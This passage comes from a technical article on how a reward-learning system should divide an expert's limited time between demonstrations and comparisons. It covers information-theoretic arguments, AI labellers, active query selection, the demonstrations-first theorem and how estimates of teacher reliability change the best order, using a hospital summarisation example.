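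The argument has limited relevance for a team deciding how to use its doctor's time, because it is based on information per token processed, and the people giving feedback usually cost more than the computing. Wang and colleagues calculated that training on one example cost between 0.002 and 0.03 cents for models of one to eight billion parameters, thousands of times less than a human label. A reward model can also score any number of episodes after the doctor has finished labelling. Computing costs matter more when a single episode runs to a million tokens.

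### Which bits matter

"Bits" means different things in these arguments. We can measure the amount of data in a demonstration by how badly the model predicts it. Thinking Machines gives a typical figure of about one bit per token, so a 100-token summary contains roughly 100 bits for a model that already knows the language. Perhaps only a few of those bits concern what the doctor wants, and they improve the model's summaries only if training can use them.

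*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* uses this distinction to explain why reinforcement learning works so well. The score measures success at the task, so the few bits it provides are all relevant, whereas most of the bits in a text help only to predict that text. According to the essay, fine-tuning a model on its own successful outputs tends to work less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning provides a loss at every token. But a few bits can change a model only slightly, so this explanation also implies that the model must already be nearly capable of the task.

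Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested the idea by limiting how much a model could store. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems but let it learn only 13 new numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong scores raised its accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, while supervised training on written solutions raised it to 83 per cent. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95 per cent and supervised training reached 84 per cent.

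Morris and colleagues attribute this to the model trying each problem several times, which lets features of its answers unrelated to the score cancel out. A demonstration has no score, so the model has to treat every detail as equally worth learning. They acknowledge that the supervised solutions were not the model's own, and that training on its own outputs might go differently. The model could also solve three-quarters of the problems before training, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks that are new to it.

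Token counts can also exaggerate how much useful information feedback contains. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines a method in which a second model gives feedback on every token the learner writes. Feedback on two different tokens can change the learner's parameters in nearly the same way, and some of the remaining changes reflect accidental features of one text. A hospital doesn't need its model to memorise a doctor's choice of synonyms, for example, but in some tasks every bit does count. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 small training runs in which a model had to memorise a random number, and the advantage of seeing the full answer was about as large as the theory predicts.

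Wu and colleagues compared a model's performance with the human time spent on its training data. They trained a six-billion-parameter model to summarize passages from books, using either demonstrations alone or demonstrations followed by about as many comparisons. With 5,000 of each, the model did about as well as with 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it did significantly better than with 20,000 demonstrations. Each comparison took a third as long as a demonstration, so the better result also needed about a third less human time. A comparison contains less than one bit and a written summary can contain a hundred or more, so demonstrations alone would be expected to do better if only the number of bits mattered.

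### Labels from AI models

A language model can also provide the feedback. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI comparison cost 6 cents, less than a tenth of their estimate for a human one. By early 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues were paying OpenAI's GPT-4o 0.11 cents for a comparison and 0.23 cents for a written demonstration. Both were hundreds of times cheaper than the human versions, but a demonstration still cost about twice as much as a comparison, and it is this ratio that affects how a team should split its budget.

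The labels also have to be accurate. Lee and colleagues' largest labelling model agreed with human annotators on 78 per cent of summary pairs, counting only pairs on which the humans were confident. If we take the human verdict as the truth, each AI label yields about 0.24 bits, at 25 cents per bit. The smallest model agreed on only 62.7 per cent, which yields 0.05 bits. In *HRLAIF*, the basic labelling method was right on 55.55 per cent of mathematics problems, and a multi-stage method on 80 per cent. Treated as two-way labels, these yield 0.009 and 0.28 bits, so raising the cost from 0.32 to 0.35 yuan per prompt gave about thirty times as much information. The labelling model was GPT-3.5, which current models far surpass at mathematics, but a small gain in accuracy near 50 per cent still greatly increases the information per label.

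However, a price per bit makes AI labels look better than they are, because it assumes their errors are independent. Lambert describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and synthetic data as the reverse. If a tired doctor picks the wrong draft now and then, her mistakes tend to cancel out over many labels. If a labelling model regularly prefers a fluent summary to one that mentions the kidney test, the learner will pick up that preference, and more labels will reinforce it. The team can remove some biases it knows about. Lee and colleagues found that their models' choices depended on which summary came first, so they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

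The remaining bias did little visible harm in Lee and colleagues' experiments. For summaries, human judges preferred the model trained on AI labels to the supervised baseline 71 per cent of the time, and the model trained on human labels 73 per cent of the time. They had no preference between the two models when they compared them directly. Adding AI labels to human ones was no better than using human labels alone. But these were summaries of Reddit posts, which most people can judge. For medicine and law, Lee and colleagues still recommend trained human experts as the standard.

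For the hospital, this suggests having the doctor label some of the same pairs as the model. With 200 such pairs, the team could estimate their rate of agreement to within about six percentage points and see which faults the model tends to overlook. At the speeds Wu and colleagues measured, the labeling would take between 7 and 13 of her 200 hours.

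## Choosing the next question, and why demonstrations usually come first

The time needed per bit of information changes with every answer the learner receives, so a team with two hundred hours of a doctor's time can choose each request based on the answers so far, rather than fix its mixture of demonstrations and comparisons in advance. Robotics researchers have developed a rule for making these choices, and a theorem based on it implies that demonstrations should come first.

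### The selection rule

Jeon and colleagues pointed out that their choice model leads directly to such a rule, because it gives a probability to every possible answer to every kind of request. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, included the cost of each question and a condition for stopping. Put together, the procedure is:

1. Start with a belief, which is a probability for each reward function the learner considers possible.
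2. List the requests the learner could make, such as a summary of a particular letter or a choice between two particular drafts.
3. Compute the expected information gain of each request.
4. Subtract the cost of the request, expressed in bits.
5. Make the request with the highest net gain and update the belief by Bayes' rule.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when every request has a negative net gain.

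Suppose the doctor with three unknown wishes, about doses, wording and the position of the follow-up test, makes no errors in comparisons. Her summaries always show what she wants on doses and wording, but she is careless about the test and puts it where she wants it only 60 per cent of the time. A summary takes her 6.5 minutes and a comparison 4, as in Wu and colleagues' measurements, and the team decides that one bit of information is worth ten minutes of her time.

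| Round | Request | Expected gain (bits) | Cost (bits) | Net gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary | 2.03 | 0.65 | 1.38 |
| 1 | A comparison on any one point | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Another summary | 0.03 | 0.65 | −0.62 |
| 2 | A comparison on the position of the test | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 3 | Another summary | 0 | 0.65 | −0.65 |
| 3 | Any comparison | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

The learner asks for a summary, then for a comparison on the position of the test, and then stops. A second summary would add almost nothing, because the doctor would repeat what the learner already knows and be just as careless about the rest. A less reliable teacher lowers the expected gains in the table, which can change the order.

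Information gain subtracts the teacher's own uncertainty, so it favours questions that the teacher can answer easily but whose answers the learner can't predict. An older method, volume removal, considers only the learner's uncertainty and favours questions whose answers seem equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues show that this can fail when the two options are identical. The learner can't predict which one the teacher will pick, so volume removal gives the question the highest possible score. Information gain gives it the lowest, because the answer would teach the learner nothing.

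They also tested the two methods on people, with 15 participants on two simulated tasks and 12 on a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced which question. Participants rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier on all three tasks.

The same formula works for other kinds of choice. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a designer picks from small sets of candidate reward functions, and the method chooses each set by its expected information gain. But *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) points out that even questions that are informative and easy to answer may seem arbitrary or misleading to people, who can't see what the robot already knows.

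### Costs and stopping

Step 4 is awkward because there is no natural way to convert between bits and minutes. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) uses a rule of this kind as a baseline for a robot that can ask about a user's preferences or request a demonstration of a skill. The rule needs a scale factor to make costs comparable with gains. It also counts skill separately from preferences, since a demonstration can teach a robot how to do a task as well as what the user wants.

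*Beyond Labels* (2026) proposes dividing a question's information by its cost instead of subtracting the cost, so the learner picks the question with the most bits per unit of cost. Its questions ask people to rank or select from a set of items, and larger sets always yield more bits, so a learner that ignored cost would always show the largest set it could.

Subtraction and division can lead to different orders. Suppose the doctor judges three pairs of drafts for the same letter. She reads the letter only once, so each comparison takes about 2.3 minutes. Subtraction still puts the summary first, at 1.38 bits against 0.77. Division puts a comparison first, at 0.43 bits per minute against 0.31. Division gives the quicker plan here, because three comparisons settle everything in 7 minutes, while a summary and a comparison for the same letter take 8. But bits per minute is never negative, so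 the team can't use division to decide when to stop.

For the method that subtracts a question's burden from the information it yields, Bıyık and colleagues give a proof that the learner should stop exactly when the best net gain is negative. Later answers partly repeat earlier ones, so a series of questions can't yield more information than the sum of what each would yield if the learner asked it now. If the burden of every question outweighs the information it would yield now, the same is true of any series of them.

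This argument treats the questions as fixed in advance, and it can fail when the learner chooses its second question after hearing the first answer. Suppose the doctor wants either a list or prose. If she wants a list, she cares only whether the test comes first or last, and if she wants prose, she cares only whether it is plain or clinical. All four possibilities are equally likely. The team has prepared three comparisons, each costing 0.55 bits:

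- A list against prose, which she answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, yields 0.53 bits.
- Two lists with the test in different places yield 0.50 bits, because a doctor who wants prose picks at random.
- Two prose drafts yield 0.50 bits for the same reason.

Every net gain is negative, so under the rule the learner stops at once. But if it asks about the format first and she picks the list, comparing two lists yields 0.90 bits. Together the two questions yield 1.43 bits, more than the 1.10 subtracted for asking them. A learner that can plan two or three questions ahead may therefore do better than the stopping rule. The rule is still a reasonable approximation, since in Bıyık and colleagues' own simulations on four tasks it ended the questioning close to the best point on average.

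### The demonstrations-first theorem

Bıyık and colleagues also used the selection rule to prove that collecting demonstrations before comparisons yields at least as much information as collecting them afterwards. They treat demonstrations as passive, meaning that the learner has no influence over what the teacher shows, so a demonstration has the same content whether it comes first or last. Comparisons are active, because the learner picks the options to suit its current belief.

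Let $D$ be the demonstrations, $c^*$ the answer to the question the learner would choose after seeing them, and $\tilde{c}$ the answer to the question it would choose without them. The proof has three lines:

$$\begin{aligned} I(r; D, c^*) &= I(r; D) + I(r; c^* \mid D) \\ &\ge I(r; D) + I(r; \tilde{c} \mid D) \\ &= I(r; \tilde{c}, D) \end{aligned}$$

The first line splits the total into the information from the demonstrations and the further information from the answer. The second line holds because the learner chose the question behind $c^*$ as the most informative one to ask after $D$. The third line recombines the two parts. A given set of answers leads to the same final belief in any order, so $\tilde{c}$ and $D$ give the same total information whichever came first.

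The case of the careless doctor shows where the advantage comes from. Before the learner sees her summary, three comparisons look equally good. If it happens to ask about doses, it gains one bit, and the summary then adds only 1.03 bits because it repeats the answer about doses, for a total of 2.03 bits. A learner that starts with the summary finds that only the position of the test is still unclear, asks about that, and ends with all three bits. The first learner would also have ended with three if it had asked about the position.

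The proof would work equally well for any passive source, such as the hospital's written guidelines. It doesn't justify putting demonstrations first when a team draws its pairs of drafts at random, because those comparisons don't use the belief either. It also doesn't apply when the learner chooses which letter the doctor should summarise, since the demonstration is then active too. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that with several active sources, the best order may depend on how informative and costly each one is.

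The theorem also takes the number of demonstrations as given. It shows that a team already planning to collect a demonstration should do so early, but not that the demonstration is worth collecting. It assumes the teacher would demonstrate the same thing at any time, but a doctor who has just read ten drafts without the kidney test might take more care to include it.

### From one question to several

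Bıyık and colleagues write the proof for a series of questions, so its second line needs a stronger assumption. That line holds if the learner picks the best possible set of questions after the demonstrations, because the set it would have picked earlier is still one of its options. It also holds if the learner follows the best possible plan for choosing each question in response to the last answer. But such a plan is generally too hard to compute, so their method greedily picks the best single question each time, without considering the ones that will follow. They note that greedy selection by information gain has no theoretical guarantee.

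A greedy learner can in fact learn less by starting with the demonstration. Suppose six points about the summary are open. The learner has no idea about four of them: length, tone, doses and the position of the test. On the other two, the greeting and the use of abbreviations, it is already 70 per cent sure, so each of them holds 0.88 bits. The doctor's summary would reveal only the length and tone she wants. She also has time for two of the following questions, each of which asks her to pick the best from a set of drafts:

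| Question | Points it settles | Gain before the summary (bits) | Gain after the summary (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Length, doses, greeting | 2.88 | 1.88 |
| B | Tone, position of the test, abbreviations | 2.88 | 1.88 |
| C | Doses, position of the test | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If the summary comes first, it yields 2 bits and makes C the most informative question. Once the doctor has answered C, A or B adds only 0.88 bits, so the greedy learner ends with 4.88 bits. If the questions come first, the greedy learner asks A and then B and ends with 5.76 bits, which is all there was to learn, so the summary adds nothing. A learner that planned both questions together after the summary would also ask A and B and reach 5.76 bits.

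Examples like this require questions that overlap in a particular way, and we need experiments to learn how often greedy selection goes wrong in practice.

### Experiments on order

Jeon and colleagues let a simulated learner choose between demonstrations and comparisons. It had to find paths across grids of 25 by 25 coloured squares, with rewards that depended on the colours it crossed. The learner asked questions on four grids and was tested on four others, with 10 rounds of questions for each of 50 reward functions. Demonstrations were best at the start, when the learner knew little, but their benefit soon levelled off. Comparisons worked more slowly but narrowed down the reward further. The learner that used both ended up behaving better on the new grids than one that used only demonstrations, and it needed fewer rounds than one that used only comparisons.

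The learner in this experiment chose the start and end points of each demonstration, so the demonstrations were active. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the result, which is separate evidence for the same order. But the simulated teacher never made a mistake, and the experiment treated a demonstration as no more effort than a comparison. Instead of using the information-gain rule, the learner judged each request by how many reward functions would remain possible afterward, using the average case for demonstrations and the worst case for comparisons. This puts a comparison at a disadvantage unless it divides the remaining possibilities in half.

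Bıyık and colleagues measured how many comparisons a single demonstration could replace. On each of three simulated tasks, they noted how well the learner had estimated the reward after one demonstration and 10 comparisons, and then how many comparisons it needed to do as well without the demonstration:

| Task | Comparisons needed with one demonstration | Comparisons needed without it |
|---|---|---|
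| Driving on a motorway | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration was therefore as useful as 10 to 25 comparisons. More demonstrations were not always better. Three improved on one in the landing task, but in the driving task they helped only during the first few comparisons. In the robot arm task, which was the hardest to demonstrate well, three demonstrations did worse than one but better than none. Bıyık and colleagues explain that several poor demonstrations can make the learner confident in the wrong reward function, and it then needs extra comparisons to recover.

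They also ran a study in which 15 people taught a physical robot arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Each person used two systems. The first learned from five demonstrations, and the second learned from one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. Participants judged that the second system did the task better and said they would rather use it again. The robot trained only on demonstrations often didn't try to reach the goal, because it had learned to give too much weight to avoiding the obstacle.

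However, participants didn't find the mixed system any easier to use. According to the Stanford AI Lab's account, the computer took about 45 seconds to generate each question. For 15 questions, that is more than 11 minutes of waiting, and one participant said the demonstrations-only system had taken less time overall. The study is good evidence that comparisons are worth adding to a demonstration. It doesn't test whether demonstrations should come first, because nobody used a system that started with comparisons.

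A separate simulation did test the order. It used four tasks, with 100 random reward functions each, and up to 15 comparisons. One learner received a single demonstration before its comparisons, another received it afterwards, and a third received none. The learner that started with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly more accurate than the one that received it afterwards. Both were far ahead of the third learner when there were few comparisons. So the theorem's prediction held even with greedy selection, but most of the benefit came from having a demonstration at all. The researchers used only one demonstration because adding more made the difference between the two orders very small.

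A demonstration can also improve the comparisons themselves. In a variant that the Stanford AI Lab describes, the teacher ranks two new robot motions together with her own demonstration, and the best of the three goes into the next question. Every question then contains at least one reasonable option, so the teacher doesn't have to choose between two equally useless attempts. In simulations, the learner needed even fewer questions with this variant.

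*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) let the learner choose among demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and yes-or-no verdicts on a single attempt. When all four were treated as requiring equal effort, the learner requested one demonstration and then switched to comparisons on nearly every task where demonstrations were available. On the landing task, it occasionally requested another demonstration. On a task without demonstrations, it requested corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions and comparisons after that. In both cases, the feedback it requested first had a large choice set.

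The order changed when Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned costs of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a verdict. The learner then selected many more verdicts, on some tasks from the start, even though the method reduces the effect of cost differences by dividing the information gain by the logarithm of the cost. A demonstration costs twice as much as a comparison here, but it needs to provide only 1.3 times as much information to be selected instead.

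On average across the tasks, this flexible learner did better than one that always asked for three demonstrations followed by comparisons. The advantage was clearest when every question started from the same situation, where a second demonstration mostly repeats the first. But the fixed learner also chose its comparisons by volume removal, so part of its disadvantage may come from asking worse questions. The teachers were again simulated, and the method assumed they were equally reliable at all four kinds of feedback.

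### Information that doesn't change a decision

So far the rule has given equal weight to every bit of information about the reward function, but some of that information may not change what the learner does. If none of the hospital's letters mentions herbal remedies, learning how the doctor wants them described could yield a full bit without improving any summary.

Decision theorists measure the usefulness of an answer by how much better a decision it allows, an idea that Ronald Howard developed in 1966 under the name of information value. For a learner choosing a policy $\pi$, the value of a question is

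$$V = \mathbb{E}_c\Big[\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}[r(\pi) \mid c]\Big] - \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}[r(\pi)]$$

Here $r(\pi)$ is the average reward of the policy's outputs. The first term is the reward the learner can expect if it picks its policy after receiving the answer $c$, and the second is the reward it can expect if it picks now. If the same policy is best after every possible answer, the value is zero. If the team can put a price on a better summary, this measure also removes the exchange-rate problem, because the team can compare that price directly with the cost of the doctor's time.

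An answer can have no decision value even when it concerns something important. Suppose the learner assigns a 90 per cent probability to the doctor wanting doses included, and she answers comparisons correctly 85 per cent of the time. A comparison about doses would yield 0.15 bits of information, but neither answer would change the learner's behaviour. Even if she picked the draft without doses, the probability that she wants them would fall only to 61 per cent, so the learner would go on including them.

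Two such comparisons can be worth asking, however. If she picked the draft without doses both times, and her errors were independent, the learner's confidence would fall to 22 per cent and it would leave the doses out. Asking both questions raises its chance of choosing correctly from 90 to about 95 per cent. A learner that considers the decision value of only one question at a time would never ask the first. Information gain avoids this problem because it counts progress towards a change of mind.

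*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) combined the two ideas. Its method finds a few policies that could plausibly be the best, picks the two whose difference in reward is most uncertain, and asks the question expected to be most informative about that difference. In the paper's example, a robot can collect food for a person but has time for only a short route. Both plausible routes include the cherry and exclude the pear, so the robot can solve the task by asking only about the apple and the corn, which takes two questions instead of four.

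On two larger simulated tasks, a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the learner could ask a simulated expert for 20 ratings of short clips. The table shows the regret, which is the amount by which the robot's final behaviour fell short of the best possible:

| How the learner chose its questions | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
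| By information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| By Lindner and colleagues' method | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing by information gain about the reward did no better than choosing at random, because many of the questions concerned places the robot had no reason to visit. The new method succeeded by asking about the parts of the reward that affected its choice of policy, without necessarily learning the reward more accurately overall. These differences are unusually large. In a driving simulation, the new method was only slightly better than information gain, and on a few standard movement tasks it did worse than random choice. It also took about 40 hours of computing on the corridor tasks, compared with two or three for the simpler methods.

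A team can also decide in advance which differences between reward functions matter. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer supply a measure of how similar two reward functions are in practice, such as whether they rank behaviours in the same order. The learner then picks questions that are likely to bring its estimate close to the truth by that measure. This is useful when the questions and the eventual task come from different settings. For example, a team that cares about scientific articles might ask people to compare ordinary paragraphs, because that is easier. In the paper's experiments, the method did up to 85 per cent better than choosing questions by information gain at learning rewards that carried over to a new setting.

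The case for putting demonstrations first also holds if the learner picks the single question with the highest decision value instead of measuring progress in bits. It can still choose at least as well after a passive demonstration as before it, and the final belief still doesn't depend on the order of the answers. But the choice of comparisons changes. After the doctor's first summary, the hospital's model should ask about pairs of drafts that it might really produce and that differ in ways she would care about.

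The narrower focus is a disadvantage if the task later changes. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method is designed for a single environment and may not produce a reward model that works well in others. If the hospital plans to use the same model for maternity ward letters next year, a question about pregnancy warnings may be worth asking now, even though the answer wouldn't change any cardiology summaries.

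## How a teacher's skill and errors change the best order

The theorem that favours starting with demonstrations doesn't show that they are worth collecting. If the doctor writes poor summaries, the team may do better to spend her first hours on comparisons. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, by Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues, makes the most direct case against a fixed order, arguing that a learner should estimate how reliable its teacher is at each kind of feedback and choose what to ask for accordingly.

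### Why a low β hurts demonstrations more

Ghosal and colleagues simulated teachers on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured squares, where each colour had its own reward. A teacher could demonstrate a path, compare two paths, or stop the robot partway along a path. At first the teacher had the same rationality coefficient, β, for all three. Demonstrations yielded the most information only when β was high, even though they have by far the largest choice set. When β was low, comparisons yielded more.

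The researchers explain the switch with a smaller environment, which can be adapted to the hospital example. Suppose the doctor cares about only one feature of a summary, either drug doses or clinical abbreviations, and wants either as much or as little of it as possible. That makes four possible reward functions, or two bits of uncertainty. There are 44 summaries she could write, 22 that vary each feature. In each set of 22, two are extreme (every dose or none, for example) and twenty are moderate, with ten leaning each way. For the feature she cares about, the extreme she wants scores 3 points, moderate summaries leaning toward it score 1, moderate summaries leaning away from it score −1, and the opposite extreme scores −3. Summaries that vary the other feature all score 0.5.

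For a comparison, the learner shows her the two extremes for one feature. It doesn't know which feature she cares about, so half the time it asks about the wrong one and she picks at random. Even a perfect teacher therefore yields only half a bit per comparison on average. The Boltzmann formula gives these results:

| β | Chance that she writes the best summary | Chance that she picks the right draft, if she cares about the feature | Bits from a demonstration | Bits from a comparison |
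|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 95% | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 23% | 99.8% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 75% | over 99.9% | 1.56 | 0.50 |

The scores and the number of summaries are illustrative, but the researchers' own version also switches sharply near β = 1. The switch happens because there are so many moderate summaries. Each is less attractive than the best summary, but an unreliable teacher usually writes one of them, or writes about the wrong feature, so the learner finds out little. A comparison between the extremes removes the moderate options.

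The number of features has the opposite effect. Comparing the extremes would beat a demonstration at every β if the doctor could care about only one feature, but if she could care about any of fifty, nearly every comparison would be about something that doesn't matter to her.

Comparisons also need well-chosen pairs. The researchers measured each kind of feedback by its most informative question, so a team that picks its drafts at random can't count on the advantage in the table. When Larian and colleagues drew pairs of paths at random in a task with lava, few pairs differed in how much lava the paths touched, and the learner learned less from comparisons than from stops.

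### Trusting a teacher too much

The learner also has to interpret the answers, which requires its own estimate of β, the teacher's reliability. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, when the teacher's true β was below 1, a learner that always assumed β = 1 behaved much worse than one that knew the true value, but the same assumption did hardly any harm when the true β was above 1.

The reason lies in how the learner treats mistakes. If the teacher never errs, the true reward function is always among the best explanations of her choices, whatever β the learner assumes. But suppose she chooses option $c$ when the best option was $c^*$. A learner that assumes a coefficient of $\hat\beta$ then gives her choice this probability under the true reward function $r^*$:

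$$P(c \mid r^*, \hat\beta) \le e^{-\hat\beta\,[r^*(c^*) - r^*(c)]}$$

If the mistake lost two points, the limit is 14 per cent at $\hat\beta = 1$ and less than 1 in 20,000 at $\hat\beta = 5$. At the higher value, the learner almost rules out the truth because of one mistake.

The learner's estimate of a teacher's skill matters for the order of feedback, because later answers have to correct any mistake it causes. For example, a hurried doctor might write the best of eight possible summaries 30 per cent of the time. If the learner knows this, her summary makes the reward function that ranks it best three times as likely as any other, and one contradicting comparison with 85 per cent accuracy is enough to outweigh it. If the learner believes she writes the best summary 90 per cent of the time, that reward function becomes 63 times as likely as any other, and outweighing it takes three such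 comparisons.

Assuming too low a β also causes problems, since the learner can ask the wrong questions. In one experiment, Ghosal and colleagues simulated a teacher who was poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1), better at stops (β = 1) and very good at comparisons (β = 10). They gave some learners the true values and told others to assume 1 throughout, separately for choosing questions and for interpreting answers. The true values mattered most for choosing questions, because a learner that assumed 1 underestimated how good the comparisons would be. In another experiment, the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, and the misinformed learner assumed 10 for all of them. It still asked mainly for demonstrations, which was sensible, but it gave them too much weight, so the true values mattered more for interpretation.

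An unreliable teacher can be useful if the learner knows how unreliable she is, because her mistakes show how close two options are in value. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) gave their learner every teacher's rationality parameter, β, and it often learned more from a less rational teacher than from the most rational one.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested the value of knowing β on seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. To make demonstrating difficult, the researchers had the marker move six steps a second and keep sliding in the same direction if the participant didn't press a key in time. Using an estimated β instead of 1 significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit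 was clearest when the learner could choose from both kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001).

These p-values probably overstate the certainty, since the 35 results came from only seven people. The study is evidence that a learner should use its teacher's β, but it is only indirect evidence against the usual order, because no learner was trained on demonstrations first and comparisons second.

### Measuring β with a known reward

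To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues told the teacher which reward function to use and then asked for feedback. Because the right answers were known, the learner could search for the β that made the teacher's actual answers most probable. In the simulations, five answers for each of four known reward functions, or 20 per kind of feedback, were enough to estimate β with an average error of about 0.05 for demonstrations, comparisons and stops.

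The hospital could do this with a scoring sheet that awards, say, two points for the follow-up test and one for the doses, and subtracts one for each abbreviation. The doctor would write and compare summaries as if the sheet expressed her own wishes. The researchers acknowledge it may be hard to get someone to adopt a reward function this way, and a doctor following a sheet may be more careful than usual.

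The hospital should also expect a less precise estimate. If the doctor picks the better of two drafts 15 times out of 20, and the drafts always differ by one point, the best estimate of β is 1.1. But varying her success rate by one standard error in either direction gives a range of about 0.6 to 1.7. Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, so the team should interpret her answers using a value near the bottom of that range.

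Teachers differ, so each needs a separate estimate. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) note in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that annotators and researchers in three well-known projects disagreed 23 to 37 per cent of the time, although each project treated its feedback as coming from a single teacher. Their method gives each teacher a β and a price, and plans which teacher to ask and when. It can estimate β from a set of recorded preferences.

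Estimating β often helps, even though a single number can't describe every kind of error. Ghosal and colleagues simulated teachers who were short-sighted and also fixed on the most intense moments of a path. Regret was 0.37 with β assumed to be 1, 0.11 with an estimated β, and 0.05 with full knowledge of both biases, where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is acting at random. For teachers who were too optimistic about where their actions would lead, estimating β brought no improvement. This optimism distorts demonstrations, because the teacher has to plan them, but doesn't affect comparisons between two finished paths, so a team that suspects this bias has a reason to start with comparisons.

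### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz and colleagues studied a wider range of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, ratings from 1 to 10, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between two such groups. They trained reward models on 10,000 simulated pieces of each kind, then used those models to train policies. They did this in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving.

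Without added noise, scores and comparisons for groups of situations generally worked best, although demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat ordinary comparisons. In three environments, some policies matched the expert that had supplied the feedback, but in others, such as those with the swimming robot and a four-legged robot, the policies fell well short.

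When feedback was noisy, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost much of their correlation with the true reward. Those trained on demonstrations lost less, but their correlation was low from the start. Those trained on group scores were the most robust. But correlation was a poor guide to behaviour. With a humanoid robot, reward models that correlated weakly with the true reward still produced nearly expert policies. Moderate noise sometimes improved the policies, especially with corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from concentrating on very small differences.

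Metz and colleagues combined all six kinds of feedback by averaging the predictions of the separate reward models. This matched the best single kind for one running robot, but did no better than the average single kind for a two-legged walker.

The problem may have been averaging separate models. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) instead fitted one reward function to demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, the joint method scored 100 in a grid world with a cliff, and averaging separate models scored 55. Part of its success came from having more feedback in total. When the researchers limited the total to 64 pieces of feedback, the joint method scored 62 with all four kinds and 99 with only demonstrations and ratings.

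They also tested what happens when the learner overestimates the reliability of one kind of feedback. In two grid worlds, the combined model kept 90 per cent of its performance when it assumed a β of 5 for comparisons and the true value was 0.01, but only 38 and 50 per cent when it assumed 10 for demonstrations and the true value was 0.1. The learner had only one demonstration, but wrongly treating it as nearly perfect was enough to make it outweigh most of the evidence from 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops.

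All this feedback was simulated, so it can't show which kind people give most reliably, and the best order depends on that. Metz and colleagues set the noise to comparable levels for every kind, but a real teacher may be excellent at comparing and poor at demonstrating. They made demonstrations worse by randomly altering the recorded positions and movements, whereas a doctor's bad summary usually has a more meaningful fault, such as a missing test. Their noise reversed comparisons mainly when the two clips were close in value, and they acknowledge that this may not capture slips and misunderstandings. Demonstrations may also have been at a disadvantage because they came from imperfect trained policies, while the ratings and comparisons came directly from the true reward.

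### When the learner is wrong about the options

A teacher can look unskilled because she didn't have the options that the learner thinks she had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this for demonstrations in small grid worlds with lava. They compared a learner that was wrong about the teacher's choice set with one that was right about it. In this table, regret is how much worse the misinformed learner behaved, and a negative number means that it behaved better:

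| The learner's error about the choice set | Could the teacher have given the best demonstration? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Includes options she didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Includes options she didn't have | No | 0.23 |
| Both | No | 2.06 |

The errors did almost no harm on average as long as the best demonstration was available to the teacher. The effects of leaving out options and adding imaginary ones provably cancel out exactly if both errors are equally likely and the teacher would make the same choice from either set. An individual error can still make the learner overconfident or underconfident.

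The last row is much worse because of a few cases with very high regret, the highest almost 25. Suppose the doctor wants short summaries, but the hospital's software offers her only long templates, so she picks the shortest. The set of options the learner assumes she had leaves out the longer templates she rejected and includes much shorter summaries that she couldn't choose. Her choice is the longest option in that set, so the learner infers that she likes long summaries.

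Small misunderstandings can have similar effects. In another test, the simulated teacher considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the learner thought she could have stopped elsewhere. She had to cross some lava to reach the goal, and the learner misread her attitude to lava, which led to a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a choice set that is too large rather than too small, since the worst errors occur only when the teacher had an option that the learner left out. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, as the fourth row shows. Comparisons largely avoid the problem, because the learner knows which two drafts the doctor saw. A team that doesn't know what its teachers can produce therefore has another reason to begin with comparisons.

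### What to measure before fixing an order

A team can find out most of what it needs in an afternoon:

1. Reliability. The doctor works through four scoring sheets, with five summaries and five comparisons for each. At the speeds Wu and colleagues measured, this takes about three and a half of her 200 hours.
2. Time. The team records how long each answer takes, including the reading.
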